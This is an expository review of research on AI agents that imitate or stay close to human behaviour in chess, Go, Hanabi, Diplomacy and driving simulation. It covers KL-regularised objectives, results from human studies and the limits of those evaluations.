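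*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling moves with always choosing the most likely one, in games against people. Its program, Allie, learned from 91 million human games. Versions of Allie then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, the version that sampled performed like a player rated 2136, and the version that always chose the most likely move performed like a player rated 2260. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 124 points higher would score about 67% against the other. The second version always imitated a 2500-rated player, so its results against weaker opponents can't be compared fairly with those of the version that sampled.

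Neither version came close to a rating of 2500. A third version searched ahead, and searched longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. It played at a rating of 2528 and predicted human moves no less accurately, at 55.9% compared with 55.7% without search. At ratings of about 2300 and above, search improved the predictions.

A model gets the highest move-matching accuracy by always predicting the most likely move, for the same reason that other cooks could more easily predict the agent that always fetched a plate than the one that drew its actions from the population. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict the most common action, but not that an agent playing that action every time would behave like the population.

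### Reward minus a penalty for unusual play

Search makes an imitator stronger, but too much of it turns the imitator into an ordinary engine. Jacob and colleagues control this by giving the agent two aims, to earn reward and to stay close to a policy learned from human games, which they call the anchor policy. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent gives to action a, τ(a) the anchor's probability for the same action, and Q(a) the expected reward. The agent maximises

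U(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) ÷ τ(a)]

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence of the agent from the anchor. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises departures from human play.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase U, so the derivative of U must be the same for every action:

Q(a) − λ log [π(a) ÷ τ(a)] − λ = constant

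Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts with what people do and shifts probability towards the actions that pay more. If the anchor treats all actions as equally likely, only the exponential part remains. This is the formula for the observer who expects efficiency, with reward in the place of negative cost and 1/λ in the place of β.

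Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but B has the higher expected reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5. The ratio of B to A is 0.25 under the anchor, and the formula multiplies it by exp(0.1 ÷ λ). With λ = 1, that factor is 1.11, so the agent chooses B about 22% of the time. With λ = 0.02, the factor is 148, and the agent chooses B 97% of the time.

The table adds the average surprise for a partner who expects ordinary human play, and for one who has learned the agent's policy.

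| λ | Chance of B | Expected reward | Surprise if the partner expects human play | Surprise once the partner knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | 20% | 0.520 | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 1 | 22% | 0.522 | 0.75 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.540 | 1.13 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.597 | 2.27 bits | 0.18 bits |

At λ = 0.1, the agent earns more than the anchor, but its most likely action is still A. Its move-matching accuracy in this situation would therefore be the same as the anchor's, even though it chooses B twice as often. It is the hardest of the four to predict in the long run because it divides its choices almost evenly. A long-term partner would be better off with either a closer imitator or a stronger optimiser. This result depends on the invented figures, but it shows that an agent whose behaviour falls between typical and optimal can be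 harder to predict than one closer to either.

The penalty's effect also depends on how much is at stake. The agent never takes an action that the anchor gives zero probability, but it may still take one that the anchor gives a one-in-a-thousand chance if the reward is large enough. The agent therefore departs from human behaviour where it gains the most reward by doing so, which may well be where a surprise matters most to a partner.

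### What the penalty achieves in each game

In chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on moves that look promising or that have high probability under the human model. The share of visits to each move then becomes the agent's policy. This has nearly the same effect as the formula above, although the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, from the anchor to the agent. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little.

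They tried several strengths of pull towards the human model. The table shows how often each version named the move that a person played.

| Players predicted | Human model alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
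| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search improved the predictions in every row, and some of the settings that improved them also won over 90% of games against the human model without search. This contradicts McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who found that search cut Maia's accuracy by 5–10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's use of a standard engine's settings.

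The gains were small, but they grew with the players' rating and were larger still when a network predicted players stronger than those it had learned from. A little search therefore seems to change an imitator's play in the same direction that people's play changes as they improve. Jacob and colleagues tested the agents' strength only in games between programs.

Diplomacy is closer to joint work. Seven players compete for territory, but they often need each other's support, and they all give their orders at the same time. Jacob and colleagues used the version without messages. The reward for an order depends on what the other six players do, so their program, piKL-HedgeBot, simulates the current turn many times. It keeps a running average of how well each option has done and applies the formula to every player. The options are up to 30 sets of orders per player, taken from the human model.

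With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the anchor policy did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the anchor. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without any penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Two earlier agents trained by trial and error matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

In games among eight different programs, the agent with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9% on average, compared with 31.3% for the best agent without the penalty and 7.9% for pure imitation. Its lead over the unpenalised agent is small relative to the margin of error, but its lead over pure imitation is large. The penalty may help because a Diplomacy agent has to predict other players' moves, and search without the penalty predicts moves that people and their imitators don't make.

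Jacob and colleagues also tested the approach in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Adding search that favoured human-like moves greatly improved the score, and the agent predicted human moves at least as well as the imitator did.

A pure imitator is too weak to be typical of good players, and a pure optimiser is stronger than it needs to be in ways that people don't recognise. Between them is a range of settings where an agent can become stronger without playing less like people, so typical and strong play aren't two ends of a single scale. Added strength reduces the resemblance only beyond that range, as with the weakest pull in chess, where accuracy fell below that of imitation alone.

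### Forecasts that run in one direction

In all of these tests, a program predicts people. Its success doesn't guarantee that people could predict the program, which nobody tested. Maia-3 was trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, and it still predicts the wrong move 43% of the time. A human opponent knows much less about how players at a given level play. Even an agent that matched those players perfectly would surprise an opponent who was mistaken about how they play.

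The players' comments on Allie show that human-like play can differ from the play people expect. Many players were positive, and some said that it made human mistakes. But players repeatedly complained about its blunders late in the game, although its predictions of human moves get more accurate as a game goes on. Zhang and colleagues caution that all the players knew they were playing a program, which may have affected what they noticed. A person who expects a machine to play precisely at the end of a game could find an ordinary human blunder very strange.

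Chess and Go players also have no reason to help their opponents predict them. In joint tasks, people steady their timing and exaggerate their movements so that a partner can predict them. An agent anchored to records of competitive games learns none of these habits and may learn to set traps.

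## Games played with partners of different skill

Players of the card game Hanabi win or lose together, so unlike chess players, they have good reason to be predictable. They can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's moves what the other knows and wants. Several research groups have used the game to study what happens when a skilled player or an AI agent plays with a stranger.

### What a hint means

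The two-player game uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Both players hold five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand and uses one of eight tokens. The pair gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a colour.

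The aim is to build up each colour in order from 1 to 5. The pair earns a point for every correct card, up to 25, and loses a life for every wrong one. In some versions, a pair that loses all three lives scores zero.

There are only 20 possible actions (playing or discarding any of five cards, or hinting any of five colours or five numbers), so each has to convey a lot. If a player has just drawn a card and their partner hints that it is red, the hint literally conveys only the colour. But *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a common convention in which a hint about a newly drawn card means "play it now". Another is to discard the oldest card that nobody has hinted at. If only one partner knows a convention, the other may discard a useful card or play one that loses a life.

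### Training a partner for strangers

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes piKL3, a Hanabi agent built from about 240,000 games that people played on the website BoardGameArena. The pairs in these games averaged 15.9 points. A model trained on the games to imitate the players scored 19.7 when paired with a copy of itself, partly because it always took its most likely action.

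The first of three training steps modelled stronger players as well as average ones. Hu and colleagues added search to the clone, with Jacob and colleagues' penalty for unusual play, and varied the penalty's weight, λ, to produce players of different strength. They then trained a new model on 250,000 games generated this way. It could play at several levels, and scored between 21.8 and 22.7 when paired with itself.

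Next, an agent learned by trial and error to play with this model. Such an agent may find odd moves that happen to make its simulated partner play slightly better but would confuse a person. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues had it choose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log τ(a)

where Q(a) is the expected number of further points and τ(a) is the clone's probability for the action. They set λ to 0.1. If the clone gives one action a probability of 50% and another 1%, the agent takes the rarer one only if it expects to gain at least 0.4 points by doing so (0.1 × log 50). The penalty therefore mostly decides between actions of similar value.

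In the last step, during play, the agent searches ahead before each move but departs from what it learned in training only when it expects a large gain. This is meant to prevent disasters in situations that never came up in training.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained another agent with the original clone as its partner and no penalty, much like the clone-trained agent in the Overcooked experiments. Both this agent and piKL3 are adapted to ordinary players, but training also pushes piKL3 somewhat towards playing like one.

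### Human experts with strangers

In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with a human expert, one with the clone-trained agent and one with piKL3, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had each played Hanabi for over 500 hours. The agents paused longer over less certain choices to hide their identity. Volunteers rated their own skill level, and the table shows their average scores with standard errors.

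| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Hu and colleagues call the human experts' overall result "perhaps surprisingly low". The overall gap between the experts and the agents is small relative to the standard errors, but it combines two much larger gaps in opposite directions. The 42 non-expert volunteers averaged 11.7 points with a human expert and about 16.5 with either agent. The 14 expert volunteers did far better with another expert than with the agents.

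The large standard errors suggest that many games either went well or ended in zero. For example, ten zeros and seven scores of about 22 would give almost exactly the beginners' result with human experts. Disagreement between partners about what hints meant would explain this pattern, since a player who misreads three hints can lose all three lives and end the game with a score of zero. The experts' scores with each other varied too little to include a zero.

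Hu and colleagues suggest that experts work well together because their behaviour is more predictable and their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. This fits the chess result that very strong players are predictable, but mostly to a forecaster who understands their play. Someone who follows the same forums as an expert may be able to predict the expert's hint, while a beginner may not understand it at all.

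Another possible explanation is that the experts didn't adapt enough. They could have dropped their conventions and given only hints that a beginner would understand. But they had only one game to find out who they were playing with, and they couldn't chat. They probably also had little practice with strangers, since many advanced players stick to people they know and discuss their strategy after games. They were also paid for their time, not their score. By contrast, the human expert who did fairly well with strangers in Overcooked had trained to adapt to different styles.

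Based on the agents' results, I think conventions explain more than adaptation does. The clone-trained agent had practised with only one model of an ordinary player, so it had little reason to learn to recognise different kinds of partner. It still did about as well with beginners and intermediate players as piKL3, which had practised with several skill levels. Knowing what BoardGameArena players usually mean by a hint was apparently enough. Hu and colleagues also report that agents trained without human data score about 16 with a clone of human players, whereas their own two agents score about 23. The two explanations are compatible, though, because better adaptation could have made up for the experts' unfamiliar conventions.

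The result is evidence against modelling an agent on experts if it has to work with the general public, at least when experts have conventions of their own. It doesn't show that a typical player would have been the best partner for these volunteers, because they never played with an intermediate human player or with the clone itself.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the clone-trained agent (p = 0.097), and got the full 25 points in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which step produced piKL3's advantage, if the advantage is real.

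Experts scored higher with both agents here than in the single anonymous games. They may have learned the agents' habits, which would fit the argument that consistency matters more as partners get to know each other. But they were also paid by the point and knew they were playing with a machine. A few lost games could also account for much of the low average in the first experiment.

### What people like in a Hanabi partner

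Siu and others had already compared a learned agent with a rule-based one in 2021, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. According to the 2025 paper, a higher score didn't lead to a higher rating, and people reacted especially strongly to moves that seemed irrational. The 2021 study didn't settle whether people would prefer any learned agent to a rule-based one.

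In the 2025 experiment, 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, from a pool of eight agents, then rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "The bot is predictable". Siu and colleagues summed six of these answers into a teamwork rating and compared it with measurements of each agent from games without people. Because the rating combines trust, predictability and other items, the correlations don't show what made an agent seem predictable.

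Some of the highest-rated agents were trained with off-belief learning, a method that uses no human data. The most basic of them acts only on information from the game itself and doesn't assume that its partner's moves carry any hidden meaning. Each more advanced agent assumes that its partner plays like the agent one level below. These agents did better than SmartBot, a rule-based agent that follows common human conventions. Most participants had little or no experience of Hanabi, so they may not have known those conventions, but they needed only the rules to understand a literal hint.

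When an agent that moved at random was left out, the teamwork rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the score people achieved with the agent and 0.30 with the entropy of the agent's actions, so people tended to prefer agents that used a wider variety of moves. This is compatible with the argument that randomness makes a partner hard to predict, because the two kinds of entropy differ. Siu and colleagues counted how often an agent took each action over whole games, while the entropy in the formula for surprise measures how much an agent's actions vary in the same situation. An agent that always plays a card it knows to be safe, and otherwise always gives the most useful hint, takes many different actions but is completely predictable to a partner who knows the rule.

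Another measure was how much one player's action reveals about the partner's next action. Agents with intermediate values got the highest ratings. Two of the agents with the highest values got poor ratings, and Siu and colleagues suspect that these agents coordinate in ways people can't follow, which would be another case of a private convention.

People also seem to dislike obviously bad moves. Participants could press a button when they found their partner's last move questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card it had enough information to know was unplayable, although such plays were rare in games between agents. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a card known to be playable 1 percentage point more often goes with a rating 9 points lower on a scale of 0 to 35. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this on more than about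 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate goes beyond the data. With only seven agents left, all these correlations are also less certain than the hundreds of individual ratings make them look.

If people do react this strongly to obvious blunders, an agent that copies even typical human mistakes could be harder to work with. Siu and colleagues wanted to test agents that imitate people, including piKL3, but the models weren't public.

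### Strong chess engines with weak teammates

Human players often adopt a move that a chess engine recommends, then find that they can't follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a strong agent as compatible with a weaker one if the weaker one can take over at any point and still play well. In practice, this is close to predictability, because the weaker player has to continue the stronger one's plan without any explanation.

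They tested this in two kinds of team chess. In a "tag team", each side has a strong senior player and a weak junior one who can't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. In "hand and brain", the senior (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior (the hand) chooses a move for it. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain with a weaker partner, he often chooses slightly worse moves that suit his partner better.

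No people took part in the experiments. The juniors were copies of the Maia network that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The standard senior was a version of Leela with an estimated rating of about 3050, well above any human. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives:

- Tree adds search to Maia, so it plans as though everyone will play like Maia.
- Expector considers who might make each of the next two moves in a tag team, predicts what they would do, and picks the move with the best average prospects. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each type of piece.
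- Attuned is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each agent's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, each agent faced a team of Leela and Maia.

| Senior player | Tag team with Maia | Hand and brain with Maia | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
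| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag team), 4.5% (hand and brain) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three alternatives lose badly to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when each is paired with a junior. Maia, which most resembles the junior, is by far the worst senior. So neither playing worse nor resembling the partner is enough to make an agent a better partner. As in Overcooked, the successful agents account for how an ordinary player behaves without simply copying one.

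Part of their success came from mistakes by the opposing junior, though. Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, Expector's own moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the average reductions from their juniors' moves were 3.37 points for Expector's junior and 4.21 for Leela's. To separate the possible causes, the researchers built one version of Expector that only tries to lead the opposing junior into mistakes and another that only tries to help its own junior. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57.0%. A model of ordinary players was therefore useful for helping a weak partner, but even more useful for tricking a weak opponent. In hand and brain, Tree made its partner's moves slightly worse and won because its opponents made larger mistakes.

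In the most useful experiment for separating skill from habits, a weakened version of Stockfish replaced Maia as the partner. It played at the same level as Maia but in a very different style. The Expector and Attuned agents designed for Maia each scored only 44% with this new partner. An Expector designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it, but 43.5% with Maia. Evidently, an agent that knows how good its partner is can still do badly if it is wrong about which mistakes the partner makes.

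Hamade and colleagues also tried juniors that imitate particular Lichess players. When Expector used the general Maia network closest to the player's rating, its median score with 23 such players was 53.3%. For two other players, they built versions of Expector that used a model of that specific person, which raised the scores from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%. A model of the typical player at a given level therefore helped somewhat, but a model of the individual helped much more.

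An agent can also do badly when its partner is stronger than the one it was designed for. Seniors designed for a 1900-rated junior still beat Leela when they played with the 1100-rated one. But several seniors designed for the 1100-rated junior lost when they played with the 1900-rated one, and one scored only 37.5%. Hamade and colleagues think the agents designed for weak players took risks to set traps that better players didn't fall for. If so, the problem may be smaller in purely cooperative work, where there is no opponent to trap.

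*Modeling the Centaur* describes another simulation, which suggests why experts may be poor judges of what suits a weaker team. Maia and a version of Leela of about the same strength each proposed a move, and a manager chose between them when they disagreed. Maia alone scored 40% against the opponent. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored 48%, and making the engine search much deeper never raised this above about 50%, though the engine would have scored 94% playing by itself. The engine judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when the later moves would actually come from Maia and Leela. This resembles the mistake of a Hanabi expert who gives a hint that only another expert could use. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games reached 54%, but this advantage disappeared when Leela was much stronger than Maia.

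### One agent among six people

Researchers have also tested agents with real people in Diplomacy, a game that mixes cooperation with competition. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Diplodocus, an agent trained for the version without messages, where players signal mainly by supporting or attacking each other's units.

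During training, the simulated players differed in λ, the strength of the penalty that held them to human play. When Diplodocus plans a turn, it models the other players as if they may have any λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty constrains it much less than most of the players it models. On the opening turn it uses 0.01 for itself, which makes its openings more varied and closer to those of people. The design therefore uses separate settings for predicting typical behaviour and for the agent's own play.

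In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The score depends on how much territory a player holds at the end, and an average player gets about 14%.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score over 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held more closely to human play | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play that allowed larger departures | 26% ± 4% |
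| BRBot | Practice against a clone of human players | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% |

The two Diplodocus agents scored higher than every person who played more than two games, although Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the agents are better than the best people or BRBot. The gap between these three agents and DORA is clearer. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so DORA presumably failed here because it didn't account for how people behave. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and one said that DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do and didn't allow for vindictiveness.

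The expert reviews also describe failures to adapt. One reviewer found that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Another complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid its own good work. This resembles the Overcooked agent that dropped a routine its partner had just settled into. The same reviewer thought BRBot's friendly signals were equivalent to none because it sent them to everyone. Each of these Diplomacy agents had learned from human data what an offer of support looks like, but that didn't ensure that other players could rely on its offers.

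The reviewers also said which agent was most human-like and which they would most like to cooperate with. Two of them gave the same answer to both questions, though one chose Diplodocus-High and the other Diplodocus-Low. The third called Diplodocus-High the most human-like, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", and least wanted to work with it. This reviewer preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because it was "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances", but added that this predictability could be exploited, which is a drawback in a game where allies may attack each other. This is one person's opinion after reading 28 games, but it is a rare direct comparison that found human-likeness and appeal as a partner in different agents.

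## Driving in simulation

Driving, like Diplomacy, mixes cooperation with competition. Drivers have their own destinations, but they all need to avoid collisions and can rarely discuss who goes first. Some researchers give an automated car a model of how people drive and let it plan around them. Others train the car itself to drive somewhat like a person. Much of this work takes place in simulators, where the other cars often replay recorded driving.

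### Cars that predict drivers

Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, describe increasingly complex models that an automated car can use to predict a human driver. The simplest assumes that the driver will keep the same speed and direction. A better one assumes that the driver will do whatever suits them best, regardless of the automated car. The most complex also accounts for the driver's reaction to the automated car. The car needs this last model to merge confidently into a tight gap, because it must predict that the driver behind will slow down and make room. This model takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers' program uses it only when the likely benefit is worth the delay.

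A planner that Sadigh and others introduced in 2016 also predicts how people would respond to the car's manoeuvres, then chooses the manoeuvre with the best expected result. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, call it one of the most influential planners of this kind. Eight people drove with it in a top-down simulator, and the systematic analysis covered only coarse outcomes, such as whether the person yielded. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that planning and prediction depend on each other, since the car's actions affect the drivers it is trying to predict.

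Many of these planners assume that people choose well, apart from some random error. They use the exponential formula for the observer who expects efficiency, but the car is now the observer. However low β is, the formula never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) looked for situations where people are more likely to choose the worse action.

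They asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. In one version, the light turned red 95% of the time, so stopping was the better choice. In the other, it turned red 5% of the time, so driving on was better on average, but most people still said they would stop. Participants chose the better option in 93% of trials where its advantage was large, so they weren't answering carelessly.

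Kwon and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give small probabilities too much weight. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

weight = p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ = 0.6, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13%. Suppose, for illustration, that the fine for lateness is $50. Going on costs $25 on average (5% of $500) but feels like about $67, so the driver stops. The full model also distorts the sizes of gains and losses. It predicted people's answers much better than the standard model when the risk was low, and about equally well when the risk was high.

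This study surveyed people rather than having them drive, and their answers may differ from what they would do at a real yellow light. But Kwon and colleagues also tested the idea in person, with ten people who stacked cups alongside a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished sooner when the robot's model accounted for this caution, because the robot no longer reached for the cup they wanted.

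In all of this research, the car or robot predicts people, not the reverse. The findings support giving machines a model of what people typically do, including their typical mistakes. Kwon and colleagues stress that their robot doesn't become cautious itself. Their survey didn't cover whether a car that copied this caution at yellow lights would be easier for the driver behind to anticipate.

### Self-play held close to human driving

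A car that learns to drive by self-play can end up with conventions that no person shares. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may arrive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Cars trained only with copies of themselves may also drive much closer together than human reaction times allow.

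Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried to prevent this with a penalty for departing from human driving, like the one used in chess and Diplomacy. They began with 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total, from a dataset published by the robotaxi company Waymo. A clone learned to imitate the driver of the car that made each recording. Then an agent learned by self-play, using a standard method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to minimise

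(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × KL(clone, agent)

They tested the agent in 10,000 new scenes where it controlled one randomly chosen car and all the others repeated their recorded movements. It collided in 14.7% of tests, compared with 27.3% for an agent trained without the penalty. When copies of the same agent controlled every car, the rates were 6.4% with the penalty and 8.9% without it. Both agents collided more often among recorded drivers than among copies of themselves, but the penalty made the gap much smaller. The penalty also made the agent leave the road more often, in 9.3% of tests instead of 7.0%.

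The clone collided in 14.4% of tests, about as often as the agent trained with the penalty, but it reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for that agent. As in the kitchen, direct imitation produced a poor agent but helped guide one that learned by trial and error.

The order of the two terms in the KL divergence affects which typical behaviour the penalty favours. Here the clone comes first, so the penalty is infinite if the agent never does something that the clone sometimes does. This pulls the agent towards the full variety of recorded behaviour, not just the most common action. In games, however, the order made little difference.

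Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, put the agent first in the divergence and add a reward for every action a in situation s:

reward for human-likeness = log P(a | s)

P is the probability given by a large reference model trained on human driving. If other drivers expected exactly what this model predicts, the reward would be the negative of their surprise, so this method comes close to training an agent to be predictable. But that assumption is doubtful, because the model's input includes every road user in the scene, even those a driver couldn't see, and because drivers may not expect an automated car to behave like a human-driven one.

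Chang and colleagues want cars to be predictable, but they measured realism, using a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated speeds, distances and road positions with recordings. Their agent scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for their version of the 2024 method. It also reduced a measure of distance from the recorded paths by about two-thirds. The best pure imitator was more realistic, at 0.766, but ran about ten times slower. Speed matters because the agents are mainly meant to simulate traffic in tests of other automated cars.

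### How much human data does an agent need?

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the 2024 approach with over 100 times as much self-play and varied the amount of human driving data. They call this "spiced self-play" because a small amount of human data changes the overall behaviour.

In the first stage, they train a clone τ on the recordings, as in the 2024 study, and then freeze it. In the second stage, an agent π learns from scratch by self-play, with the loss

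L = L_PPO + λ × average of KL(τ(· | o), π(· | o))

where o is what the agent can observe and λ = 0.075. The average covers situations that the agent itself gets into, so the clone influences it even where no recorded driver has been. The reward is very simple: 1 point for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. The agents practised for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

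The table shows results from 10,000 new scenes. In each scene, the agent controlled the car that had made the recording, while everything else repeated its recorded movements. The imitator is a large model called SMART, and the table shows its best version for each amount of data. A trip is faultless if the car reaches the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Agent | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Faultless trips |
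|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

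With 30 minutes of human driving data, the agent's at-fault collision rate was two-thirds lower than plain self-play's and less than half that of an imitator trained on the full dataset. But the agent left the road more than twice as often as plain self-play, so the share of faultless trips hardly changed. With only 10 minutes of data, it had more total collisions and fewer faultless trips than plain self-play. The imitator had a low share of faultless trips mostly because it often failed to reach the destination.

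The difference in driving style is probably more relevant to whether people can anticipate the agent. The plain self-play agent finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average and often swerved around other cars. The agents trained with human data took 6.4 seconds, and in videos the researchers reviewed, they kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions. Their worst crash was also milder, with speed changing by 7.4 metres per second at impact, compared with 14.8 for the plain self-play agent. A person would presumably find the slower car less startling. But the recordings of human drivers last nine seconds, so even these agents probably drove faster than the people they learned from.

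The imitator trained on all the data was the most realistic on Waymo's benchmark, scoring 0.755 against 0.725 for spiced self-play and 0.680 for plain self-play. But it had more collisions than either in the full table, counting those that weren't its fault. It also collided with copies of itself in 6.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for spiced self-play with 30 minutes of data.

Variety in the training scenes mattered more than the human data. Agents trained by plain self-play on 10 scenes collided with replayed traffic 25.2% of the time, compared with close to 2% for those trained on 50,000 scenes. This supports the suspicion from the kitchen experiments that agents often fail with strangers because they end up in unfamiliar situations.

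GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, learned to drive naturally and cautiously without imitating recorded drivers. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, its designers needed nine separately tuned reward terms and several ways of randomising the simulation. One of these hides some of the other cars from an agent, which may teach it to be careful. Human recordings are therefore not essential, though they save a lot of work. But designers who tune rewards until a car drives acceptably are using their own idea of good driving, which may not match how most people drive.

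### What replayed traffic can measure

Cars replayed from recorded traffic can't brake or make room in response to an automated car. Scarì and colleagues argue that such traffic therefore can't be used to assess how well an automated car interacts with others. A low collision rate shows that the agent fits into the traffic as it was recorded, but not that other drivers could have anticipated its movements, because replayed cars have no expectations to measure.

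The test also favours agents that drive like the person in the recording car. The surrounding drivers reacted to that person, perhaps by slowing to let them in, and the replay preserves the gap. An agent that arrives at the same place and time will find the gap open, while one that arrives two seconds early may hit a car that would have braked on a real road. The 2024 study avoids part of this problem by putting agents in the place of randomly chosen cars, but the gaps around those cars also fitted their original drivers.

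Counting only at-fault collisions removes some unfair cases, but it also excludes one of the most obvious accidents that an unpredictable car could cause. Under this rule, the agent is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of it and the agent is moving towards that vehicle. If the agent brakes for no apparent reason and a car hits it from behind, the collision is not counted.

Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6% for plain self-play, 2.5% for spiced self-play with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes. So collisions that the rule doesn't count as the agent's fault were more common with human data, at least with the smallest amount. The most likely reason is that the agents trained with human data drive more slowly, and replayed cars, which can't slow down, run into them. That would be harmless, but the test can't distinguish it from braking that would have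 surprised a real driver.

Another result shows how much the score depends on whether an agent is tested with the kind of traffic it was trained on. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly against replayed traffic, at-fault collisions in that traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than any rate in the table. The rate was higher, at 0.8–1.2%, when the same agents drove with copies of themselves. They had evidently learned to cope with cars that never react, which is of limited use on roads where other drivers react.

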